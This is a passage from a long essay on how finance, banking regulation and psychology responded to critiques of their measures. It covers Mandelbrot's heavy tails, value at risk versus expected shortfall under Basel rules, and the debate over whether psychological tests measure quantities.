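### Why the field chose as it did

Salazar gives mathematical difficulty and economic theory as the reasons. In the 1960s nobody in economics or physics knew how to handle infinite variance, and the theory of market equilibrium relied on techniques that required finite variance. For a young economist such as Fama, working out new statistics for stable distributions would have been a long and difficult detour. Mandelbrot moved on to other subjects, and in 1982 he blamed the slow progress partly on his own "failure to push its development". This account fits Fama's 1970 remark about reluctance well. But Salazar is wrong to write that testing "invariably vindicated" Mandelbrot's hypothesis,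 because Officer's work on sums of returns and the comparison by Blattberg and Gonedes both counted against it.

De Bruin and Walter argue that finance kept variance because of its research habits. They compare finance with game theory, where theorists responded to awkward results by refining John Nash's definition of equilibrium rather than reconsidering it. They say finance academics decided around 1965 to ignore the evidence against the normal curve, and later protected the curve by "model tinkering", adding jumps and changing variances as ancient astronomers added epicycles to the orbits of planets. They consider an addition good if it uncovers something real, as air resistance does in the physics of falling objects. Merton's jumps meet this test only in part, because his model does not explain when or why they occur. ARCH meets it more clearly, because volatility does persist from day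 to day and the model measures how long. De Bruin and Walter also admit that Mandelbrot, in a sense, only changed an exponent.

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski emphasized the role of econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Infinite variance threatened regression methods that economists used far beyond finance, so they had more to lose than one theory of share prices. Cootner's alarm about obsolete tools supports this explanation. But econometricians did change their methods when ARCH arrived, and they now routinely correct their standard errors for a changing variance. They were apparently willing to repair their methods but not to replace them all at once.

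MacKenzie used Lakatos's word "monsters" for the stable distributions, which statisticians around 1980 still regarded as theoretical curiosities because of their infinite variance. The comparison with Lakatos's polyhedra works well if we divide the story in two. Until the early 1970s, most economists left stable distributions out of their theories. Clark's clock and Engle's changing variance then let them reinterpret heavy tails as the expected result of normally distributed shocks. Jonquières did much the same when he recounted the faces of Kepler's urchin, but his only support for the recount was that it preserved Euler's formula, whereas Clark could point to trading volume and Engle to the bunching of large changes.

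Finance seems to have first adopted variance and the assumption of normal returns because they were convenient, and later evidence justified only the use of variance. That evidence largely explains why the field kept variance after 1972. It doesn't explain the earlier years, when Markowitz's portfolio theory became the basis of the field even though the best published tests of daily returns still favoured Mandelbrot. According to Mandelbrot, the small community of quantitative finance also wrongly concluded that Officer had discredited the evidence against the normal curve, which helped clear the way for theories that assumed normal returns. Officer had in fact found that long-period returns were still not normal and that daily returns had heavy tails.

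### The physicists' version

Physicists are often praised for taking up Mandelbrot's distributions after economists had dropped them, but Jovanovic and Schinckus (2013) show in *Econophysics* that physicists had also hesitated over infinite variance. A physical quantity such as temperature must be finite, so a process with infinite variance seemed impossible to them. They solved the problem by cutting off the tail. In a *truncated Lévy flight*, which Rosario Mantegna and Eugene Stanley introduced in 1994, changes follow a stable distribution up to some maximum size, and larger changes either do not occur or quickly become very rare.

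The cutoff makes the variance finite, so sums must eventually become normal, but this can take a very long time. The number of changes needed is on the order of the ratio of the cutoff to a typical change, raised to the power alpha. If the cutoff is 100 times a typical change and alpha is 1.5, the distribution of the sum still looks Lévy stable until the sum contains roughly 1,000 changes. For one-minute changes, that is about two and a half trading days.

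Mantegna had first applied the idea to finance in 1991. A 1996 paper by Stanley and colleagues started the new field of *econophysics*, Budapest held the first conference in 1997, and the official classification of physics subjects included the field from 2003. Electronic trading had meanwhile produced records of every transaction, which suited physicists used to large data sets. The exponent of 3 that econophysicists found in 40 million price changes lies outside the stable range, so Jovanovic and Schinckus go too far when they write that the transaction records gave firm proof that markets follow stable processes.

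Mandelbrot called truncation an "extremely dangerous dead end". The great attraction of his 1963 model was that the same law held for a day, a month or a year, and a cutoff destroys this because it fits only one time interval. He thought people had always liked such corrections mainly because they avoid an infinite variance. This criticism applies to physicists as much as to economists, since both made the variance finite, and it weakens Salazar's contrast between physicists who respected the facts and economists who protected their theory. The physicists did, however, keep the extremes at the centre of their work, while most finance theorists treated them as a complication. Salazar describes the influence of econophysics on financial economics as still marginal.

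By then Mandelbrot had changed his mind about variance. His 1997 model has a random walk on an uneven clock, as Clark's does, but the clock's busy and quiet periods cluster at every scale, from minutes to decades. The model allows any alpha above 1, but Mantegna (2026), in *Was Benoit Mandelbrot a hedgehog or a fox?*, points out that it fits the data best when the variance is finite. Mandelbrot never gave up *scaling*, the idea that one rule should connect short and long periods. Mantegna's essay appeared in a March 2026 issue of the journal *Œconomia* on Mandelbrot's legacy. In the same issue, Ippoliti (2026), in *The problem of stock market mathematics and Mandelbrot's bottom-up approach*, separates Mandelbrot's method from the top-down econophysics of Didier Sornette, so not everyone regards the physicists as his direct heirs.

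Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who helped to found econophysics, is sympathetic to Mandelbrot but also rejects infinite variance. In *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026), he writes that the tails are fat everywhere "but not Lévy-stable", that very large returns are rarer than a stable law predicts, and that moments exist at least up to some order. He prefers models in which volatility itself has a long memory. Economists have also moved closer to Mandelbrot. Walter, in *Jumps in financial modelling*, describes two rival programmes, one refining Black–Scholes and one following Mandelbrot. In his account, models in which time runs unevenly seemed to unite them in the 2000s.

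### A verdict on finance

Researchers who study daily volatility have changed their default tool. They now start from ARCH, GARCH or a related model, and few would assume independent normal returns without justifying it. Introductory teaching changed much less. De Bruin and Walter found that most business-school finance was still built on the assumption that price changes are normally distributed and continuous, and variance remains the textbook measure of risk.

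Researchers also narrowed their claims unevenly. They can no longer say that daily returns are normal, and careful ones report standard errors that allow for changing variance. But those who use portfolio theory still rank investments by mean and variance, usually without warning that two portfolios with equal variance can lose very different amounts on their worst days.

Economists do not seem to have systematically re-examined the older studies, although Fama had warned in 1963 that much of that work might be doubtful. Officer's result made it easy to avoid doing so, because a finite variance removed the most alarming reason for doubt. But even with a finite variance, a standard error that assumes constant variance can be badly wrong if the variance changes, and a few extreme days can still dominate a sample.

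Finance therefore accepted Mandelbrot's critique only in how it modelled volatility. It was right to reject infinite variance for most shares and currencies, although it did so before it had good evidence. It had much less reason to keep treating variance as an adequate summary of risk. By Mandelbrot's count, ten trading days produced 40 per cent of the return on the Standard & Poor's 500 index in the 1980s, which an investor could not have learned from the variance alone.

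## Did market crashes change how banks measure risk?

Traders and banks had more at stake than academics, who could keep using variance as their measure of risk without losing money when it failed. In 1987, 1998 and 2008, some traders and banks lost far more than their models had predicted.

### The crash of 1987 and the price of options

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones average fell 22.6 per cent. The Standard & Poor's 500 index lost about 20 per cent, and futures on that index, which should have moved with it, fell 29 per cent. According to MacKenzie, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange almost didn't reopen. Its traders normally settled about $120 million of gains and losses each evening, but that night they owed twenty times as much. By morning $400 million was still missing, and the exchange's bank agreed to cover it three minutes before trading began.

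Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein later calculated how unlikely the fall in futures was under the assumptions of the Black–Scholes formula. If volatility is 20 per cent a year, the standard deviation for one day is about 1.26 per cent, so the fall was about 27 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a fall is roughly 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

The formula prices an option from five inputs: the current price of the asset, the strike (the price at which the holder may buy or sell), the time left, the interest rate and the volatility. Traders can look up the first four, so they can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce an option's market price. This is called the *implied volatility*. If the formula's assumptions hold, all options on the same index with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever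 their strike.

Before the crash, this was roughly true of options on the S&P 500. Afterwards, options that pay out only if the index falls a long way became much more expensive relative to the others, and they have stayed so. Implied volatility is now higher at low strikes than at high ones, a pattern known as the *volatility skew*. Suppose the index stands at 100, and a trader sells a one-month option that gives the buyer the right to sell at 90. Ignoring interest, the formula gives a price of about 7 cents if volatility is 20 per cent and 45 cents if it is 30 per cent. A trader who uses 20 per cent for a strike of 100 and 30 per cent for a strike of 90 therefore charges about six times as much for protection against a crash as one who uses 20 per cent for both.

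Traders still use the Black-Scholes formula, but they enter a higher volatility for options with low strike prices. They also still quote prices to each other as implied volatilities. Riccardo Rebonato, who ran quantitative research at a bank, joked that implied volatility was the wrong number, put into the wrong formula to get the right price. The adjustment works less well for hedging, because the formula does not predict how the skew, the variation in implied volatility across strike prices, will move. Researchers built more elaborate models for that purpose in the 1990s.

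After the 1987 crash, option traders kept using the Black-Scholes formula but entered higher volatilities for options that protect against a crash, a pattern called the volatility skew. This looks like a way to shield the formula from contrary evidence, since traders choose the input that produces the right price. But they also changed what they charged, and buyers of crash protection have paid extra for the risk of extreme losses ever since. The skew doesn't tell us how heavy the tails are, because part of the extra price may be a reward for bearing a risk that most investors want to avoid.

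MacKenzie argues that finance theory changed markets as well as describing them. If traders who used Black–Scholes moved prices towards its predictions, the good fit before 1987 was weaker evidence for the model than it appeared. He also thinks economists were right to keep models with some false predictions. Nobody believed one leading model's implication that all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions, but economists still found the model useful. That defence suits a formula for comparing option prices, but is less convincing for a model that determines how much money a bank needs to survive.

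### Value at risk

In the late 1980s Dennis Weatherstone, a senior executive at the bank J.P. Morgan, wanted a one-page report each afternoon on how much the whole bank might lose by the next day. His staff answered with *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a set period. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

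J.P. Morgan published its method and data for free in 1994, under the name RiskMetrics, and other firms quickly adopted them. RiskMetrics was a simple relative of the ARCH models. It set today's variance at 94 per cent of yesterday's variance plus 6 per cent of yesterday's squared return. If the standard deviation was 1 per cent and the market then fell 5 per cent, the new variance would be 0.94 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, and the new standard deviation about 1.56 per cent. RiskMetrics then assumed the next day's return was normally distributed and multiplied the standard deviation by 1.65 to get value at risk at the 95 per cent level. On a $100 million holding, value at risk would rise overnight from $1.65 million to about $2.6 million.

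In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate capital for trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders are hurt. The Committee chose the 99 per cent level and a ten-day period, but let banks multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten to get the ten-day figure, which assumes independent returns with a finite variance. Banks then had to hold capital of at least three times the ten-day figure.

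The multiplier of three was a crude allowance for errors in the models, but Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, found a justification for it in 1997. For any symmetric distribution with a finite variance, the loss that a bank exceeds one time in 100 is at most 7.07 standard deviations, about three times the 2.33 for a normal distribution. The multiplier therefore allowed for very heavy tails, provided that the variance was finite and the bank had estimated it correctly.

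### The objections

Value at risk is a percentile of the distribution of losses. Percentiles exist whatever the tail exponent, so Mandelbrot's critique does not directly invalidate the measure. It does apply to banks that calculate the percentile from a standard deviation and a normal curve. Many banks avoided assuming a normal curve by calculating how past market changes would have affected their current holdings and taking the percentile from those results, although a year or two of data contains few extreme days.

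Critics had two objections to value at risk that applied even if a bank calculated it perfectly. One was that it does not show how large losses beyond the threshold could be. For example, a trader might sell insurance against a crash that has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening tomorrow. He collects the premium on almost every day, and his value at risk at the 99 per cent level is zero whether the crash would cost $1 million or $1 billion. Limiting traders by value at risk therefore gives them a reason to take such positions.

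The other objection was that value at risk can penalize diversification. It is not *subadditive*, meaning that the value at risk of two holdings together can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans of $100, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of defaulting and losing everything. Since 0.8 per cent is below 1 per cent, each loan has a value at risk of zero at the 99 per cent level. But the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6 per cent, so the pair has a value at risk of $100. The bank could bring the figure back to zero by lending the whole $200 to one of the borrowers, which is riskier.

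In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath made subadditivity one of four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure. *Expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst stated percentage of cases, meets all four. In its worst 1 per cent of cases, each loan loses $80 on average, because it defaults and loses $100 in 80 per cent of them. The pair loses about $100.64 on average in its own worst 1 per cent, less than the $160 total for the two loans measured separately.

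The anomaly disappears when the returns on all holdings follow a joint normal or Student distribution. It arises mainly with loans, sold options and other positions that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. This limits the second objection, but large banks hold many such positions, and the first objection applies to all of them.

### What 1998 and 2008 showed

Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who helped create option theory, were partners in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. According to the journalist Roger Lowenstein, the fund had calculated that it was unlikely to lose more than $35 million in a day. On 21 August 1998, days after Russia defaulted on its debt, it lost $553 million. Other firms had copied many of its trades, and when they sold, positions that had seemed unrelated lost money at the same time. Fourteen banks and brokers put about $3.6 billion into the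 fund to prevent a disorderly collapse. Many banks added *stress tests*, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, but the Basel rules still relied on value at risk.

The next failure was harder to attribute to one fund. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such move is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so the estimated standard deviations, the assumption of normality, or both were wrong. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than its value at risk on 29 days in 2007, compared with the two or three days expected if its model were accurate.

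Part of the problem was that banks had estimated the risk of mortgage securities from a few calm years of data. Expected shortfall calculated from the same data would also have been far too low. The Committee's first reform, in July 2009, required banks to add a second value at risk, calculated from a period of market stress. The package, which supervisors call Basel 2.5, raised capital requirements but did not address either objection to value at risk.

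### From 99 to 97.5 per cent

In January 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) announced that banks would have to calculate expected shortfall for a period of stress instead of value at risk, so that their capital would reflect "tail risk", the danger of rare but very large losses. Academics had recommended expected shortfall for well over a decade, so the timing suggests that the losses of 2008 prompted regulators to adopt it.

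The Committee also lowered the confidence level from 99 to 97.5 per cent, so expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. If losses follow a normal curve, those cases begin at 1.96 standard deviations and the average loss is 2.34 standard deviations. If losses follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 3, those cases begin at 1.84 standard deviations and the average loss is 2.91.

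| Loss in standard deviations | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 97.5% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Student, three degrees of freedom | 2.62 | 2.91 | 4.04 |

If returns are normal, replacing value at risk at the 99 per cent level with expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level raises the risk figure by about half a per cent. With the heavier tail, it rises by 11 per cent. Had the Basel Committee kept the 99 per cent level, the increases would have been 15 and 54 per cent. The Committee chose a level at which the two measures nearly match for a normal curve, and said in its 2013 consultation paper that they would capture broadly similar amounts of risk. It also had a statistical reason for the lower level, because in a year of 250 trading days an average of the worst 1 per cent would use only two or three days and be very unstable,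 while the worst 2.5 per cent covers about six.

Expected shortfall rises more than the old measure as tails get heavier. In a pure power-law tail with Mandelbrot's exponent of 1.7, it would exceed the old measure by about 42 per cent, even though the variance is infinite. But the benefit depends on the distribution a bank uses, and one that assumes a normal curve gets almost the same answer as before.

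Other parts of the reform probably mattered more than the new measure. Banks must calibrate their models to a period of stress and measure losses over 10 to 120 days instead of a fixed ten, depending on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge a position. The ABA Banking Journal reported the Committee's estimate that the whole package would raise market-risk capital by a median of 22 per cent at the large institutions affected. The Committee's formula still uses the older statistics to scale losses by the square root of time, so moving from 10 days to 120 multiplies them by about 3.5. Under Mandelbrot's 1963 model the factor would be 4.3.

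### What stayed

Supervisors also still use value at risk for *backtesting*, which compares a bank's forecasts with its actual results. They count the days on which losses exceeded the one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level, and many more than two or three such days in a year is evidence against the model. Statisticians have devised tests for expected shortfall, but these also require assessing the size of a few extreme losses, which is much harder to do reliably.

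Under the Basel reform, called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), banks that don't use their own models follow the *standardised approach*, in which regulators prescribe risk weights and correlations. Its main component combines positions using Markowitz's formula for the standard deviation of a portfolio, the square root of a sum of squares and correlated products. Most banks seem likely to use this approach. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS had chosen it. According to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), softening the rules should increase the use of internal models only slightly.

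The Committee at first expected national supervisors to finalise the new rules by January 2019 and banks to report under them by the end of that year, according to *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, a summary of the standard by the consultancy Management Solutions. The Committee later postponed the start to January 2022, published revised rules in January 2019, and then postponed the start again to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have implemented the rules, but the EU, Britain and the United States had not by early December 2026.

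The EU twice postponed the rules, most recently to 1 January 2027. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) acknowledges that banks held too little capital against market losses before 2008. Yet the act allows any bank whose requirement would rise to scale it back to the Basel 2.5 level until the end of 2029. The Commission is concerned about competition from American banks, which may face easier rules. The act also relaxes the requirement that banks hold separate capital for risks with too few observed prices to model. During the three years, two verifiable prices in twelve months can be enough to avoid this requirement if the bank assumes a longer selling period. The Commission adopted the act on 4 June, and the European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object, according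 to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

Britain will apply the standardised approach from January 2027 and the internal-model rules a year later. Until then, banks keep their existing model permissions, so those with approved value-at-risk models can go on using them (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). In the United States, three agencies withdrew a 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026. On 1 December, Schroeder (*Bowman*, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year. Large American trading banks still calculate their market-risk capital from value at risk, almost eleven years after the Basel Committee decided to replace it.

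## How did psychology answer the charge that it measured nothing?

Psychologists have no outside check on their measurements, whereas a bank that underestimates its risk eventually finds out from its losses. If one patient scores 20 on an anxiety questionnaire and another scores 40, no instrument can show whether the second is twice as anxious, or whether "twice as anxious" means anything. In the 1930s a group of British physicists argued that such statements mean nothing, and that psychologists who said they measured sensations were not measuring at all.

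### The committee on sensations

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist, founded the measurement of sensations in 1860. His unit was the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change in a light or a sound that a person can detect. If ten such steps separate a faint tone from a loud one, the two sensations differ by ten units on his scale. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not add up in this way. Michell (1997) writes in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* that Fechner dismissed philosophical objections as "mere writing in the sand", and that most psychologists after him ignored them too.

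In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" were possible. It became known as the Ferguson Committee, after its chairman, the physicist Allan Ferguson. Its 19 members could not agree, and in the interim report of 1938 one of them complained that his colleagues "came out by that same door as they went in". They asked for another year and spent it on one example, the *sone* scale of loudness, which the Harvard psychologists S. S. Stevens and Hallowell Davis had just published. Stevens had asked listeners to judge the ratio between two tones, for instance by saying when one sounded half as loud as the other. A tone of two sones is therefore meant to sound twice as loud as a tone of one.

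The physicists relied on a theory of measurement by Norman Campbell, one of their members. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) sets it out step by step. Campbell first required experiments to show that the property can be ordered, so that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, but the numbers don't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. Later methods measured a larger difference in hardness between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9.

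Campbell also required an operation of addition. To measure length, a physicist picks a rod, calls it 1, finds another rod that matches it, and lays the two end to end. Any rod that matches the pair gets the number 2. The operation must behave like arithmetic addition: the order of the rods makes no difference, and equal rods added to equal rods give equal totals. "Twice as long" describes a fact about rods only if these conditions hold. Nobody had found a comparable operation for sensations. An experimenter can combine two sounds by playing two tones together, but the dispute was over whether this also adds the sensations. One member called any law relating sensation to stimulus "not merely false but … in fact meaningless" until someone gave addition a meaning for sensations. Another, the physicist John Guild, wrote that calling the psychologists' procedures measurement "merely debases the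 coinage of verbal intercourse".

The physicists were right that Fechner had assumed what he needed to show, but they asked for the wrong kind of proof. Pouring two cups of warm water together does not double the temperature, but physicists still measure temperature. Campbell had accepted quantities such as density, which can't be added directly but can be derived from laws connecting mass and volume. But he considered the equal steps of the Celsius scale arbitrary because no law of temperature supported them (McGrane, 2015, *Stevens' forgotten crossroads*).

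A psychologist in 1940 could have answered the charge with an experiment. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder had published axioms that, as Michell points out, imply a test of whether differences between sensations are quantities. The test uses two sets of tones, A, B, C and P, Q, R. Suppose a listener judges the step from A to B equal to the step from P to Q, and the step from B to C equal to the step from Q to R. She should then also judge the step from A to C equal to the step from P to R. If she does not, the differences are not quantities. Michell thinks this reasoning did not reach the psychological literature until 1963.

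### Stevens changes the definition

Stevens replied by redefining measurement. In Reese's summary, Campbell had defined it as assigning numerals to things according to scientific laws. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens said he was paraphrasing Campbell when he defined it as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". But his version replaced laws, which have to be discovered, with rules, which a researcher can make up.

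He then sorted scales into four types, according to what the numbers represent and how far a researcher may change them without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers represent | Permitted changes | Example | Typical statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts | Most common category |
| Ordinal | More or less | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
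| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius temperature | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

Stevens held that a statistic suits a scale if the conclusions drawn from it survive any recoding the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any recoding that keeps the order, and the mean fails this test. Suppose two clinics ask three patients each how often they feel calm, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". The answers are 2, 2 and 5 at clinic A and 3, 3 and 4 at clinic B, so clinic B has the higher mean, 3.3 against 3.0. If "always" is coded as 7 instead of 5, the order of the answers stays the same, but clinic A's mean rises to 3.7, above clinic B's. A significance test on these means has the same problem. Clinic B has the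 higher median under both codings, 3 against 2.

Some comparisons hold under any recoding that keeps the answers in order. If one clinic's patients answered 3, 4 and 5 and the other's answered 2, 3 and 4, no such recoding could reverse the means, because the first clinic's lowest, middle and highest answers are each above the other's. Researchers who still have the raw answers can therefore check whether an old result depends on how the answers were coded.

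Stevens conceded that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not calculate means from them. In the same paragraph he invoked "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for doing so, since it often led to fruitful results. This left later psychologists with a rule against averaging ordinal scores and permission to ignore it. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected instead that designers of statistical software were using Stevens's four scale types to guide users' choice of analysis, even though critics had disputed the types since he proposed them.

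This made the sone scale a ratio scale, the same type as length. Stevens could say so because he was an *operationist*. The physicist Percy Bridgman had proposed in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations scientists use to apply it, and Stevens studied Bridgman's book in a Harvard seminar taught by E. G. Boring. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* quotes Boring's earlier view that intelligence is "what the tests test". If loudness is only what listeners report, a listener who says "half as loud" has established a ratio. Michell calls this circular, and it seems to be, because the scale shows ratios only in the sense that Stevens asked people for them.

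Stevens had a stronger argument when he denied that all measurement rests on physical addition. He pointed out that someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without putting two weights in one pan. But this argument supports looking for indirect evidence of quantity, and his definition of measurement made that search unnecessary.

### Michell's charge

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argued from the 1990s that the new definition had done lasting damage. He held that a science that measures must find out whether an attribute is a quantity and devise a way to estimate amounts of it. Intelligence might be like length, with differences that add up, or like army rank, where a colonel outranks a captain but by no particular amount. Michell thought psychologists had spent a century on instruments without finding out whether the attributes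 they studied were quantities.

He looked up the definition of measurement in 44 psychology books in a European university library. Thirty-nine gave a version of Stevens's definition, and none gave one resembling the definition in physics, where measuring means finding the ratio of an amount to a unit. He blamed the belief that every real science involves measurement, and the market for tests. By 1922, three million children a year were taking mental tests, so the profession had little reason to ask whether the tests it sold were really measurements.

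Michell later called psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, a "pathological science", meaning one that accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then hides this failure. The label probably put readers off. His argument also does less damage to psychology than the label suggests, because he accepted that a test may help predict, say, who will finish a training course. A test can do this even if the ability behind the scores is not a quantity, just as military rank predicts pay without being a quantity.

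### A test that needs only order

Decades before Michell wrote, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey had published a way to investigate the question. Their 1964 theory of *conjoint measurement* shows how to find evidence that an attribute is quantitative without laying anything end to end. It applies when two factors jointly affect a third thing that people can at least rank.

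Suppose volunteers sit in pairs of rooms with different temperatures and humidities and say only which room is more uncomfortable. One volunteer finds a room at 30 degrees and 20 per cent humidity worse than one at 25 degrees and 50 per cent. If her discomfort is the sum of a heat part and a humidity part, the step from 25 to 30 degrees must add more discomfort than the step from 20 to 50 per cent. She also finds 35 degrees and 50 per cent worse than 30 degrees and 80 per cent, so the step from 30 to 35 degrees must add more than the step from 50 to 80 per cent. The two temperature steps together then add more than the two humidity steps together, so she must find 35 degrees and 20 per cent worse than 25 degrees and 80 per cent.

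In symbols, write *a* for the contribution of temperature and *b* for that of humidity, each at levels 1 to 3. Her first two judgements are

*a*₂ + *b*₁ > *a*₁ + *b*₂ and *a*₃ + *b*₂ > *a*₂ + *b*₃.

Adding the two lines and cancelling *a*₂ and *b*₂, which appear on both sides, leaves *a*₃ + *b*₁ > *a*₁ + *b*₃. This condition is called *double cancellation*. If she judges the last pair the other way round, no choice of numbers for heat and humidity can make their effects add up. Stretching the discomfort scale doesn't change this, because the test uses only the order of the rooms. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because attributes that are merely ordered can also pass, so researchers need many such tests.

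This opened the Ferguson Committee's question to experiment. In 1972 Willem Levelt and colleagues varied the sound level in each ear separately and reported that loudness did add across the two ears, although later researchers disputed how generally this holds. Few others ran such tests. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff asked why the theory had not revolutionized psychology, and blamed the difficult mathematics, the shortage of striking results and the lack of a way to handle error. Error is a serious obstacle because a volunteer who is tired or guessing will sometimes break the condition even if discomfort is a perfect quantity. Michell added that anyone who accepted Stevens's definition would see the tests as unnecessary. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he complained that the usual psychometrics curriculum still left the theory out.

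*Understanding Measurement in Light of Its Origins* gives a reason to forgive psychologists for neglecting the axioms of measurement, because physicists did not make progress by checking them either. Physicists instead designed instruments with the help of physical theories. Psychologists rarely have a theory of anxiety or intelligence detailed enough to do the same.

### The psychometricians' reply

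The fullest defence came from two Amsterdam psychologists, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They agreed that Michell's charge fits the classical model of test scores and much everyday practice. The classical model defines a person's true score as their average over endless imaginary repetitions of the test. Anyone can define such an average for any test, so no data could contradict the model.

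They defended *item response theory*, which predicts how each person will do on each question. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

In the Rasch model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88 per cent. The model subtracts difficulty from ability, much as heat and humidity combined by addition, so Borsboom and Mellenbergh described it as conjoint measurement with room for error. Researchers regularly reject such models when the answers do not fit. They cannot separately test the assumption that ability is a quantity, because the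 model also assumes a single ability and a particular curve relating it to the chance of a correct answer, but scientists always test several hypotheses at once.

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that his charge was against psychometricians, and that it mattered which of the bundled assumptions they were willing to drop. In the six textbooks he checked, the explanations for a badly fitting model were that the test might involve several abilities or that some questions might be faulty, but never that the ability might not be a quantity. A good fit proves little, because Michell had written attitude statements with only an ordinal structure and obtained answers that fitted a related model almost perfectly.

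Michell's strongest argument is that the Rasch model derives its distances from people's random errors. Without those errors, a correct answer would show only that a person's ability was at least equal to the question's difficulty, which gives an order but no distances. The model places someone with a 73 per cent success rate one unit above the question's difficulty because Rasch chose a particular curve to relate ability to success. Another curve that also rose with ability would give different distances. Michell seems right about this. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are also right that proposing a quantity and testing its consequences is ordinary science, so "pathological" is too strong a word for researchers who reject models that fail. Neither side produced evidence that intelligence or anxiety is a quantity.

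### Construct validity

The more immediate worry for most psychologists was whether an anxiety questionnaire measures anxiety or something else. Operationism could not help them, because it defines anxiety as whatever the questionnaire measures, so the questionnaire cannot be wrong. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the formulation of the problem that lasted, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They proposed testing a measure together with the theory of its *construct*, the attribute that psychologists postulate to explain behaviour.

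A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before surgery, fall after a sedative and are higher among people with phobias. Each correct prediction supports both the theory and the questionnaire. If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl saw three possible explanations: the questionnaire does not measure anxiety, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. This is reasonable, but it also lets researchers who favour a questionnaire blame the theory or the experiment instead.

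In 1959, the psychologist Donald Campbell (not the physicist Campbell of the Ferguson Committee) and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter procedure, in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and anger, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. The two measures of anxiety should agree, which is *convergent* evidence. The anxiety questionnaire should agree much less with the measures of anger, which is *discriminant* evidence. If the anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with friends' ratings of anxiety but at 0.7 with the anger questionnaire, it is probably picking up a general readiness to complain on questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske applied the procedure to published data, and most of the measures did badly.

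In 2004, the same year as the exchange with Michell, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden attacked the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity*. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot establish this. Among primary school children, shoe size correlates with reading, vocabulary and arithmetic scores because all of them rise with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability. The definition is sound, though applying it requires a causal account of how people answer questions, which psychologists seldom have. Campbell and Fiske's procedure cannot show that a measure is valid, but it remains useful because it can expose a bad one with little effort.

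Michell extended his objection to cover construct validity in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, where he noted that psychologists conceive of the construct as a quantity. A questionnaire could therefore pass every check that Cronbach, Meehl, Campbell and Fiske proposed without anyone asking, as the physicists had, whether it measured a quantity at all. Construct validity has nevertheless spread beyond psychology, and researchers such as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, now apply it to AI tests.

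### What psychology changed

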